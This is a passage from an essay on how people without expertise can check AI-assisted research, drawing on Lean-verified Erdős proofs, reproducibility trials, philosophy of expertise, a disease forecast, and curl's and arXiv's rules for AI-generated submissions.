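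Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Its natural numbers have no negatives, for instance, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 as 5. Someone who carelessly formalised the claim that *a* − *b* + *b* always equals *a* could get a valid disproof of a true claim. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof. Epoch AI used software to write the statements for 17 problems, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, checked that each was faithful to the original.

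Even this smaller job can become a backlog. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 722 papers on 372 open problems in *On mass-produced math* (2026), and found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A mismatch was of little concern for the most striking result, a 199-page proof that restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. But OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

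A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is new or important either. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's May 2026 counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

### An amateur solves an Erdős problem

Liam Price, who is 23 and has not been to university, is the best-documented case of an untrained person using AI to solve an open problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes how, in April 2026, he gave problem 1196 from Bloom's website to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. "I didn't know what the problem was," he said. The answer looked right to him, so he sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who realised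 that it was special and alerted experts.

The problem is about primitive sets, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each member *n* gets a score of 1/(*n* log *n*), and the question is how large the total can be. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are very large, the total cannot be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved the best earlier limit, about 1.399.

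The idea behind the proof is short in the form specialists later gave it. It uses a random sequence that starts at 1 and keeps multiplying, so that each number divides the next. Two members of a primitive set cannot both appear in the sequence, because one would divide the other. The chances of the sequence passing through each member therefore add up to at most 1. With the right probabilities for each multiplication, the chance of passing through a large number *n* is almost exactly 1/(*n* log *n*), so the scores cannot add up to much more than 1 either. The probabilities come from a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics, but nobody had applied it to this kind of question.

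Lichtman called the model's raw proof "actually quite poor" and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, shortened it. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose eight authors include Price, Lichtman and Tao, then applied the method to several related conjectures. GPT models helped with these too, and one run proved a second open conjecture by itself. For a new proof of an older theorem, the human authors contributed the main construction and suggested two of the supporting results. They also rejected several remarks the model had proposed and reviewed all the final proofs. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Barreto used software from Math, Inc. to turn the solution into a Lean proof.

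Price's part was therefore small. Erdős and his colleagues had posed the question, the model found the argument, and Lean and several specialists verified it. The Lean proof alone could have made the theorem credible, but the specialists noticed that the method would work elsewhere and were the ones who could say how much the result mattered. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "reasonably interesting", and Tao thought it too early to judge its long-term significance.

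Tao says specialists missed the proof because everyone who tried the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They began by restating it in the language of probability, and the model did not. Price didn't know there was a usual approach, which may have helped, though it was the model that departed from it.

### Counting the failures

One amateur's success is weak evidence of how likely others are to succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind Epoch AI's benchmark, cites Tao's objections to this kind of evidence. People announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many attempts a solution took. They often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and it can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

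The last objection applies to many of the earlier Erdős solutions. By February 2026, AI tools had helped with around 100 of the problems. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) describes the early help as a "souped-up literature search" for existing solutions to similar problems. Castelvecchi reports that some of the solutions Price and Barreto found together before April mostly reused known techniques.

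Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each of their 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. The problems were among the hardest and most interesting on Bloom's site, so an amateur who chose easier ones would do better. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them through OpenAI's October release, which came from an internal model that amateurs could not use.

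A low success rate matters less when failures are easy to recognise. The whole benchmark run for GPT-6 Astra could have cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solved problem, and nobody had to read the 66 failures because a proof checker rejected them. Without one, a mathematician would have to read every plausible-looking attempt. First Proof, a test in which specialists set questions from their own unpublished work, had this problem. Anyone could submit AI-generated solutions in early February 2026, and nearly all were written in ordinary language. More than three months later, it was still unclear whether some were correct.

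Price and Barreto usually check a solution by feeding it back to ChatGPT to look for errors until it finds none. Many mathematicians do the same with their own drafts, but Castelvecchi notes that language models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. When he wrote in May, only a limited range of mathematics could be put into Lean, and problem 1196 was a rare case that software could formalise automatically. The October release suggests that this obstacle is shrinking quickly.

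### Outside solvers in open competitions

Long before AI models could help them, outsiders sometimes solved problems that specialists could not. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies with large research laboratories had opened to outside solvers for a prize. More than 12,000 scientists took part. Solvers were more likely to win the further their field was from the problem's.

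These solvers were trained scientists, so the study supports the idea that expertise transfers between fields, but not that expertise is unnecessary. They also chose which problems to try, and a physicist who enters a chemistry competition has probably noticed that a method from physics would work. The result therefore doesn't mean that a randomly chosen physicist would beat a chemist.

The companies could also test the proposals they received. If a solver proposed a way to make a compound, a company's chemists could try it in the laboratory, and they lost only the time needed to reject a wrong proposal. It then makes sense to invite ideas from people with unusual backgrounds, because one good idea is worth the time spent rejecting many bad ones. A company that had to act on a proposal without testing it would have had much more reason to ask about the solver's training.

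### Rerunning published studies

Most social science has no equivalent of Lean, but a similar check is possible when researchers publish their data and code. Others can rerun the code to see whether it produces the published numbers. Doing this by hand takes a lot of work. *PaperRepro* (2026), which proposes an automated system for the task, reports that reproducing 110 social science papers involved 347 researchers.

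A group led by Abel Brodeur of the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, tested how much AI helps with such checks. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams could not use AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead. Under the rules in the group's working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), each team had seven hours to reproduce a few numbers from a published study, look for coding errors and suggest two further tests of the results. People on the AI-led teams had to give ChatGPT the article, data and code without examining them.

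| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major coding errors found | Most | Fewer | Fewest |

The AI-led teams are the closest in this trial to non-experts, because they could not use their own knowledge to judge the study. They were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, so they had the advantage of knowing what to ask ChatGPT for. But they could not read the article, as a real non-expert could, and they had to try ChatGPT's Python tool first, although the original code was in R or Stata. The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and both are now old models. Brodeur and colleagues regard 37% as a lower bound on what AI can do.

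The AI-assisted teams matched the human-only teams at reproducing published numbers but found significantly fewer major coding errors, even though their members had comparable training. A team can check a reproduced number against the article, but nothing in the files shows how many errors the code contains, so finding them requires understanding what the code should do. The AI-assisted teams may have spent their time on ChatGPT's suggestions instead of reading the code closely.

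Newer systems are better at the first task. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports success with agents that write and run code themselves. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five people reproduced results from 20 papers with and without an agent running GPT-5.4. All five were the study's own authors and had a master's degree in data science and experience of this kind of work, so the study can measure how much an agent helps skilled people but not how much it would help a beginner.

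Reproduction is harder when the original code is missing or incomplete. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) traces many failures to choices that researchers don't write down, such as how they treated missing values or whom they left out of the sample. Suppose a study compares the incomes of two groups, and a tenth of the people did not state their income. An agent could leave those people out, count their income as zero or estimate it, and each choice would give a different result. If one result matches the published figure, the agent has probably found the original choice. A new study has no published figure to match, and all three results look equally finished.

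The same difficulty affects people who do original research with AI. Farach et al. (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, gave teams access to several AI tools and asked them to produce an empirical paper. The teams generated material faster than they could evaluate it together, and members who worked in private AI sessions lost track of what the others were doing. This was a small pilot, so it can only suggest that such problems are common. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. But one of its tests had only 20 runs per condition, and the researchers call that test's patterns in how people and AI complemented each other exploratory. Oversight also helps only if the overseer knows what to look for, and an outsider may not.

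### When a test takes a laboratory

In the experimental sciences a test usually exists, but it takes time and money. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25% had a smaller one.

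Checking AI output also takes up some of the time AI saves. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three-quarters a week. Codreanu says a mathematical proof can be checked with formal rules, whereas testing a prediction of what a protein does requires making the protein and putting it in a living system.

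The scientists joined the survey through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. They also estimated their own savings. Google sells AI models, though the finding that testing holds scientists back does little to promote them. The most important limitation for judging outsiders' research is that the respondents were trained scientists. They reported gaining more insights from other fields, but the survey did not test whether those insights were right.

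*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or changes. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Their training may have helped them spot doubtful answers, or the harder requests may have produced worse answers. If the first explanation is right, non-experts would be least likely to follow up on the requests where it matters most, because they would not notice that anything was wrong.

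AI makes it easy for an outsider to propose a drug target or a protein's function, but not to find out whether the proposal is right. A laboratory has to decide which proposals to test, and it already has more than it can handle. Farach et al. cite research in which people rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas but slightly less feasible. Knowing what is feasible is much of what a specialist contributes at this stage.

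### Interpretation

Some kinds of scholarship combine work that anyone can check with work that nobody can check in the same way. The historian Dan Cohen describes both in *Vibe Analysis*, a 2026 essay on how scholars use AI to examine their evidence. One colleague, Jason Heppler, asked the model Claude to find and map data on land covered by a 1937 American farm law, which took about fifteen minutes. Another, Cameron Blevins, had AI extract tables from poor scans of old documents and then built a map of how long mail took to travel between American cities.

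Cohen worries less about invented facts at this stage than he would later in the research, because the historians don't ask the AI for conclusions and the original data stay available for spot checks. If someone compares 200 randomly chosen entries with the scans and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1.5%. This comparison requires good eyesight and patience, but no training in history.

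In these examples the historians were working outside their field, since AI did the programming for them. Cohen's tests suggest that some technical knowledge still helps, for example with databases and the command line. But a historian who knows the period can see whether a map puts cities and dates in the right places, and can compare it with the records.

It would be different if someone with no training in history asked a model why the mail became faster, or how this changed people's lives. They could check that the quotations in the answer were real, but they would have no original to check the interpretation against. Historians judge an interpretation by how well it fits the other evidence, which requires knowing what other evidence exists. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) uses the term "cognitive gap" for the difference between the effort needed to check an AI contribution and the expertise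 and attention a researcher has available. It also warns of an "illusion of understanding", in which researchers feel that they understand more than they do. A fluent explanation of the past could easily create that illusion, and the reader would get no error message if the explanation were wrong.

### Causes and policy advice

Claims about causes are risky for a non-expert because the analysis can run perfectly and still answer the wrong question. Take an invented example, in which someone uses AI to find out whether a job-training programme raised earnings. The trainees earned an average of $20,000 in the year before the programme and $26,000 in the year after. Workers who did not take part earned $30,000 and then $33,000. There are at least three ways to calculate the effect:

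- Trainees ended up earning $7,000 less than other workers, so the programme seems to have done harm.
- Trainees' earnings rose by $6,000 and other workers' by $3,000, so the programme seems to have added $3,000.
- Many trainees had just lost a job. Suppose that similar people who lost jobs and had no training also went from $20,000 to $26,000. The programme then seems to have done nothing.

The software would run each calculation without a warning. Labour economists would look for the third comparison, because they have known for decades that people's earnings often dip just before they enter training and then recover even without it. A user may well learn this from a current AI model by asking about weaknesses in the analysis. The user would still have to decide whether the dip explains these particular figures, and whether the people in the third comparison were similar to the trainees.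 Earnings from several earlier years would help. A randomised trial would be the best test, but it could take years, and governments adopt many policies without one.

Advice is even harder to check. Whether to expand the programme depends on how it would affect people who haven't joined yet, what else the money could buy, and whether employers would have jobs for many more trainees. It also depends on how much the government values higher earnings for this group, which can't be determined from data. Like a forecast that compares two policies, the advice could never be scored.

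A non-expert in this position can at least report all three calculations and the assumption behind each. A labour economist could then probably say within minutes which comparison to believe and what data to ask for next.

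## How can a reader without expertise judge such an analysis?

Most readers of a job-training study have no labour economist to ask. They have the finished analysis, and sometimes a second one that contradicts it. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises the same problem when he wonders whether an ordinary man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/expert problem in *Experts* (2001), and asks how people can justifiably trust one claimed expert over another without first becoming experts themselves.

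Goldman argues that a reader who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds to think the expert has good ones. For example, a listener should give a mathematical theorem more credence when it comes from a mathematics professor than when it comes from a nine-year-old. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a reader can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past record. He wrote long before AI models could produce an analysis, and they have weakened some of these kinds of evidence much more than others.

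### Arguments and polish

Most steps in a technical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can check them. A novice also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But a novice can watch two experts debate, and if one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

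An author can paste an objection into an AI model and get a fluent reply in seconds, whether or not the objection is correct. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders found wrong recommendations written with AI more convincing than right ones written without it.

Readers can also use AI to understand the parts of an argument that are difficult only because of their vocabulary. For example, they can learn that a serotype is a variety of virus that the immune system recognises as distinct. They can then understand the claim that rhinoviruses have more than 150 serotypes, but they still have to find out whether it is true and how much it matters for a drug.

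### Agreement

Agreement among experts looks easier to use, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Suppose expert X makes a claim and expert Y agrees. By Bayes' rule, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees, given that X made the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X made the claim and it is false)

A guru's devoted followers agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that he is right, however many of them there are. The same is true of someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time, if the figure is 40% whether X is right or wrong.

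A hypothetical AI system makes a certain claim 80% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. A reader who initially thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false should become about 73% confident in it after the system makes it. Agreement from a second system, equally accurate and independent, would raise this to 88%. But if the second system repeats 90% of the first one's true claims and 70% of its false ones, its agreement raises the probability only to 77%. AI models share many of their mistakes, so their agreement often adds about this little evidence.

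In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if people choose whom to follow by results, a large following would be evidence about the leader. An AI model's popularity might be weak evidence of this kind, though people also choose models for price and convenience.

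Goldman says a second expert's agreement counts when that expert reached the view separately, such as through another experiment, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none. With AI, asking a different model to look for flaws in an analysis using other sources comes closer to meeting these conditions than repeating the original question.

### Credentials and interests

A credential shows that an author has learned a field's methods and accepted facts, and so could have checked an AI model's work, but not that the author did. The lack of a credential is also less informative than it used to be, because Liam Price submitted a correct proof without having been to university.

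To show how interests can affect conclusions, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Among studies with nonprofit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Alexander thinks AI forecasters have an advantage here because they aren't after the user's money, whereas some traders on prediction markets profit from questions whose fine print differs from their obvious meaning. He also worries that a company or government could bias a model.

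The person using the AI has interests too, and can now keep asking until the answer suits them. If one in five of a system's answers supports the author's view, an author who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one supportive answer. At $8 a run, which is what Alexander's forecast cost, that would cost $80. A reader who sees only the chosen answer cannot detect the selection, but can ask for the exact question and run it again.

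### Track records

Goldman thinks past performance may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2000, ordinary people could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. If someone makes many such predictions and they come true, a novice can infer expertise without sharing it. The same is true of a mechanic whose repairs work. There are so many possible treatments for a broken machine or a sick patient that somebody who repeatedly picks the right one is unlikely to be guessing.

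Goldman admits that novices can seldom find these records. A juror, for instance, cannot independently investigate the expert witnesses. AI has made records easier to find for forecasting, because a system can answer hundreds of publicly scored questions. However, each record applies to one version of the system, and developers often replace the model inside it. The record also doesn't measure the skill of the person who words the question and interprets the answer.

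### Experts outside their field

Many people who publish AI-assisted analysis are experts in something else. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for passing judgement in a field where one lacks competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat cancer. Vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign for the vitamin, and when studies found no such effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud.

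Ballantyne argues that competence in a field requires both enough of its evidence and the skill to interpret it. AI scaffolds make the evidence much easier to collect. Experts who trespass on another field usually defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over from their own. Ballantyne doubts this because of experiments on learning. In one, boys who had heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster than others when researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth. But hitting the target at the two depths was almost the same task, and skills transfer much less reliably between tasks that differ more.

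People also apply familiar methods to problems they don't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. An adult who tells an AI model to run a standard comparison on unsuitable data makes a more sophisticated version of this mistake.

Ballantyne accepts that people can investigate questions outside their field, which he distinguishes from holding confident opinions about them, and he allows outsiders to make conditional claims. For example, someone who knows no virology can work out that a preventive drug would cut colds by about half if it met certain targets, and leave others to say whether it will meet them. He suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, and suggests doing it with a colleague from the other field who tests the answer. He calls this an "easement",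 the legal term for a right to cross someone else's land.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, defend trespassers further, arguing that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they say outsiders almost always lack a sense of whom to defer to and how cautiously to dissent, which comes from long experience in a field. A non-expert with a good scaffold plausibly still lacks this sense. The scaffold may retrieve 212 sources, but its user doesn't know which of them specialists consider settled, outdated or eccentric. A model may have picked up some of this from the field's writing, but the user can't easily tell when it has.

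Trespassing therefore seems most excusable where a test exists, as in the prize competitions for scientific problems. Without one, a disclaimer may not be enough. *Epistemic Trepassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses still trespass if they merely add that they are not speaking as experts, and that jurors can often spot trespassing by looking at a witness's credentials and record.

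### Do these signs require expertise to use?

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are good signs, but doubts that novices can use them in a serious dispute, because applying them takes expertise. To decide whether experts agree too readily, for example, a novice must know how much experts ought to rely on one another. Some reliance is normal, since most biologists accept evolutionary theory partly on trust. Credentials don't settle disputes either, because both sides usually include well-qualified people.

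Track records have a similar weakness. If new brake pads work, the customer knows the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy concludes that people use the five signs mainly to extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to a scientist who works there. People who already trust bad sources extend that trust in the same way.

His argument is strongest for long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, where well-funded groups deliberately imitate the signs of expertise. He remarks that if track records could easily settle such a dispute, they would usually have done so already. A new AI-assisted analysis is often easier to judge, because nobody has checked it yet and a simple check may expose a mistake. But nobody can score policy advice, just as nobody can score the mechanic's advice to replace the brake pads.

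### Labels that disclose AI use

Some readers can also go by a label saying that AI wrote the text. Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, tested the effect of such labels on 30 university students, half of them from chemical or environmental engineering. The students gave their views on eight public issues, four of which required some chemistry. For each issue they read five short texts, some by people and some by AI. They then saw each text labelled as human or AI and could change their views. For half the issues, the researchers swapped the labels.

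The researchers conclude that texts labelled as AI-written were as helpful as those labelled as human-written. The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from 22 interviews, in which 12 students called the two kinds equally useful and three disliked using AI text for decisions. Those three said the AI texts had helped, but thought they might have decided differently if they had known the true sources.

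In the statistical results, students changed their minds at different rates on issues with true labels and issues with swapped labels. But the two sets covered different issues, and the paper contradicts itself about which had more changes. The researchers also kept only texts that a panel had rated above 4 out of 5 on average for accuracy and usefulness, so the students never saw a bad AI text, which is when a warning would matter most.

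The findings on readers' knowledge are clearer. None of the students noticed any sign of AI writing. On the chemistry issues, students without a chemistry background relied on the texts' conclusions and tended to stick to their first opinion, while doctoral students in the field looked at the chemistry.

Readers wouldn't learn much from an AI-use label even if they responded to it, because the same label covers both a forecast from a well-tested system and a chatbot answer that the author never read. If readers marked down all labelled work, careful authors who disclosed using AI would lose credit, while careless authors who hid it would not. Knowing what the author checked would help readers more.

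### Testing the colds forecast

A reader without expertise can look for four signs that are still hard to produce without good work: a track record scored on questions whose answers are now known, claims the reader can check one at a time, a specialist's serious attempt to refute the analysis, and an author who can explain it without AI. The forecast that gave colds a 7% chance of halving by 2040 has mixed results on these four.

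FutureSearch, which built the system, claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. Readers can't check this part of its record, and companies with good results are the most likely to mention them. Preseen, the other company Alexander tried, has a public record. According to Alexander, its system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup but was around fortieth partway through the summer one. Only two of the ten best people in spring were in the top ten again. One ranking on about fifty questions is therefore weak evidence of skill.

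Neither company has a track record of forecasting diseases fourteen years ahead. A reader could get more relevant evidence by asking the same system about intermediate steps, such as whether a product from the project will enter a phase 2 trial by the end of 2028. In its answer, FutureSearch suggested forecasting a 25% reduction by 2035, but that forecast would take nine years to resolve.

The answer's many specific claims make it easier to check, and checking reveals its misleading description of the ultraviolet trial and its mistaken objection about the budget. A reader can spot another problem without looking anything up or knowing any virology. According to the answer, "commercialization" is five to seven or more years away, which means 2031 to 2033 or later, and this leaves little room for final trials, approval and mass use by 2040. But final trials and approval come before commercialization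 if the term means putting the product on sale, and after it if the term means handing the product to a drug company. The whole timetable depends on which meaning is intended.

Readers can also check how the reasons fit together. The answer describes four requirements that must all be met. If each independently had a 50% chance, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, which is close to the system's 7%. But the fourth requirement, that somebody can measure the decline, has no effect on whether colds decline. Without it, the chance doubles to 12.5%. The answer as Alexander published it doesn't give a probability for each requirement, so readers can't tell from it whether the system wrongly counted the fourth, but a user could ask for those probabilities.

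Spot checks of the 212 sources would help less. If a reader picked 20 at random and each one supported what the answer said about it, probably fewer than 14% of the citations would be bad. The reader still could not tell from this check whether the system had missed an important study.

Nobody in Alexander's account tried to refute the forecast. Asking a specialist in drug development to identify its weakest step would probably have helped him more than collecting more probability estimates. Specialists aren't always better at estimating the final number. Virologists, for example, made poor forecasts of the novice laboratory trial.

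When a specialist finds nothing wrong, how much a reader can conclude depends on how hard the specialist looked. Suppose half of such analyses have a serious flaw, and specialists wrongly object to one sound analysis in ten. If a careful review catches 70% of the flaws, an analysis that passes still has a 25% chance of being flawed. If a quick look catches only 20%, the chance is 47%, so a colleague's remark that it "sounds right" is almost no evidence that it is. Ballantyne also asks how an outsider can know that the chosen specialist is representative. For the colds forecast, a reader could ask both someone who develops such products and someone who doubts them. A claim that both accept is less likely to reflect the interests of either.

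The colds forecast has no human author who could explain it. Alexander did not produce the reasoning and doesn't claim to have. The system would answer questions about its forecast, but those answers would be newly generated text and might not describe how it arrived at 7%.

When a person signs an analysis, a reader can test their understanding in a ten-minute conversation without AI by asking which assumption matters most, what would change the conclusion and what they checked. The designers who could not answer any questions about their own AI-assisted notebooks would have failed this test. Failure doesn't prove that the analysis is wrong, but it means the analysis needs other support, such as Lean provided for Price's proof.

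After these checks, a reader has good reason to think colds probably won't halve by 2040, but little reason to prefer 7% over 15%.

### Does judging the process let in well-formatted nonsense?

A reader can't rely on the appearance of a good process, because someone who knows nothing can still follow a template, cite real sources and attach a probability. The novices' notebooks on employee departures looked complete too, and a correctly filled-in ACH matrix can still rank the wrong hypothesis first. AI models produce matrices and reference lists as easily as polished prose. Critics might therefore say that a reader should judge the person instead.

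A check is useful to a reader without expertise only if unsound analyses usually fail it. Suppose 5 of 100 analyses are sound, and a check of their format passes 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the others. About 80 analyses pass, and only 6% of those are sound. If a stricter check also passes 90% of the sound ones but only 5% of the others, about half of those that pass are sound.

A reader without expertise can check forecasts by scoring them against outcomes, and proofs by running them through a proof checker. Good formatting can't improve the result of either check. Where neither is available, critics of non-expert analysis have a stronger case, and the reader should give real weight to whether the author, or someone who reviewed the work, knows the field.

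Judging an analysis by the analyst's credentials can also lead readers to accept nonsense. Pauling had better credentials than almost any scientist alive, but his Nobel Prizes were no evidence that he was good at judging medical treatments. A reader who relied on them would have taken vitamin C to cure a cold. Ballantyne compares an expert who makes claims outside their field to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it. The sensible response is to ask the pianist to play some jazz, and readers can likewise ask an AI system or its user for results on similar questions.

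## What do institutions require of AI-assisted work, and what should they require?

Courts, journals and government departments receive too much work for their staff to spend an afternoon checking each piece, so they need rules about what to accept. Each rule also determines who does the checking. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, have tried several rules since 2025 and published what happened.

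### Bug reports to curl

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimates that up to 30 billion copies of the software are in use, including in phones and cars. Anyone can report a security flaw to his team, and until January 2026 the team paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Stenberg explained that they stopped paying because people were asking chatbots to find flaws and submitting the answers unchecked. About one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. Stenberg lost a lot of time on a report from May 2025 that looked credible and included debugging output but described a function that curl does not have.

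He had tried milder measures first. He added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly helped a little.

In February, after the payments ended, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But the team had switched to a different reporting platform at the same time, so he couldn't tell which change was responsible. The team switched back on 1 March, still without payments, and reports soon arrived faster than ever. In April, Stenberg estimated in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the rate was about double that of 2025. Nearly all the reports involved AI, but 15 to 16% identified real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before people used AI for this. In October,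 he reported in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been practically gone since spring.

Ending the payments may have discouraged people who would send anything for a chance of $10,000. Better AI models probably had a larger effect, since maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Reports now often include a small program that triggers the flaw, so the team can test the claim without knowing anything about the sender.

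The maintainers are nevertheless under more pressure than before. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg in *The pressure* as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. Stenberg's weekly report, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reports about ten a day for one week in October.

Even accurate reports take time to sort, because someone has to decide how serious each flaw is. When Anthropic scanned curl in November at the maintainers' request, it reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that the suggested repair would have created the flaw it warned about. The AI found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but it rarely judged correctly whether the problem endangered anyone. That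 depends largely on how people use curl, which its maintainers know better than most.

On 26 October the curl team began to handle security flaws in public, except those in the two most serious classes. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this lets more people share the work but gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw. The team also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes. Stenberg suspects that some contributors send long AI-written explanations because they don't understand what their agent produced.

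### Journals and arXiv

Scientific journals agreed early on who is responsible for AI-assisted work. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, said that an AI model cannot be an author because it cannot be held responsible for the work. Human authors must disclose that they used AI and take responsibility for the result.

arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before peer review, has the same principle but far fewer people to enforce it. Its *Spinout FAQ* puts its staff at nearly 30, with volunteers moderating the papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. They generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or roughly 300 for each member of staff.

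arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year. In autumn 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because so many seemed to be AI-written. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) tested this reasoning and found that AI-written text was more common in review papers. But there are so many more papers of other kinds that the rule misses about 85% of the AI-written ones. Under the rule, the section on computers and society, which covers ethics, law and education, could lose half its papers. That section probably attracts more authors from outside computer science than most. The test also measured only whether AI wrote the text, which is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

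In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time authors to be endorsed by an established arXiv author in their field. Until then, an email address at a reputable institution had been enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The change is meant to reduce fraud, and it affects outsiders most. Liam Price, who used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an Erdős problem, would have needed a number theorist to endorse him before he could post the solution on his own, even with a complete Lean proof. People without an endorser can still publish on their own websites or submit to a journal.

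In May, arXiv clarified that authors who don't check AI output face a one-year suspension. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Many suspended authors must then get papers through peer review before posting them, typically three times. Research integrity specialists welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

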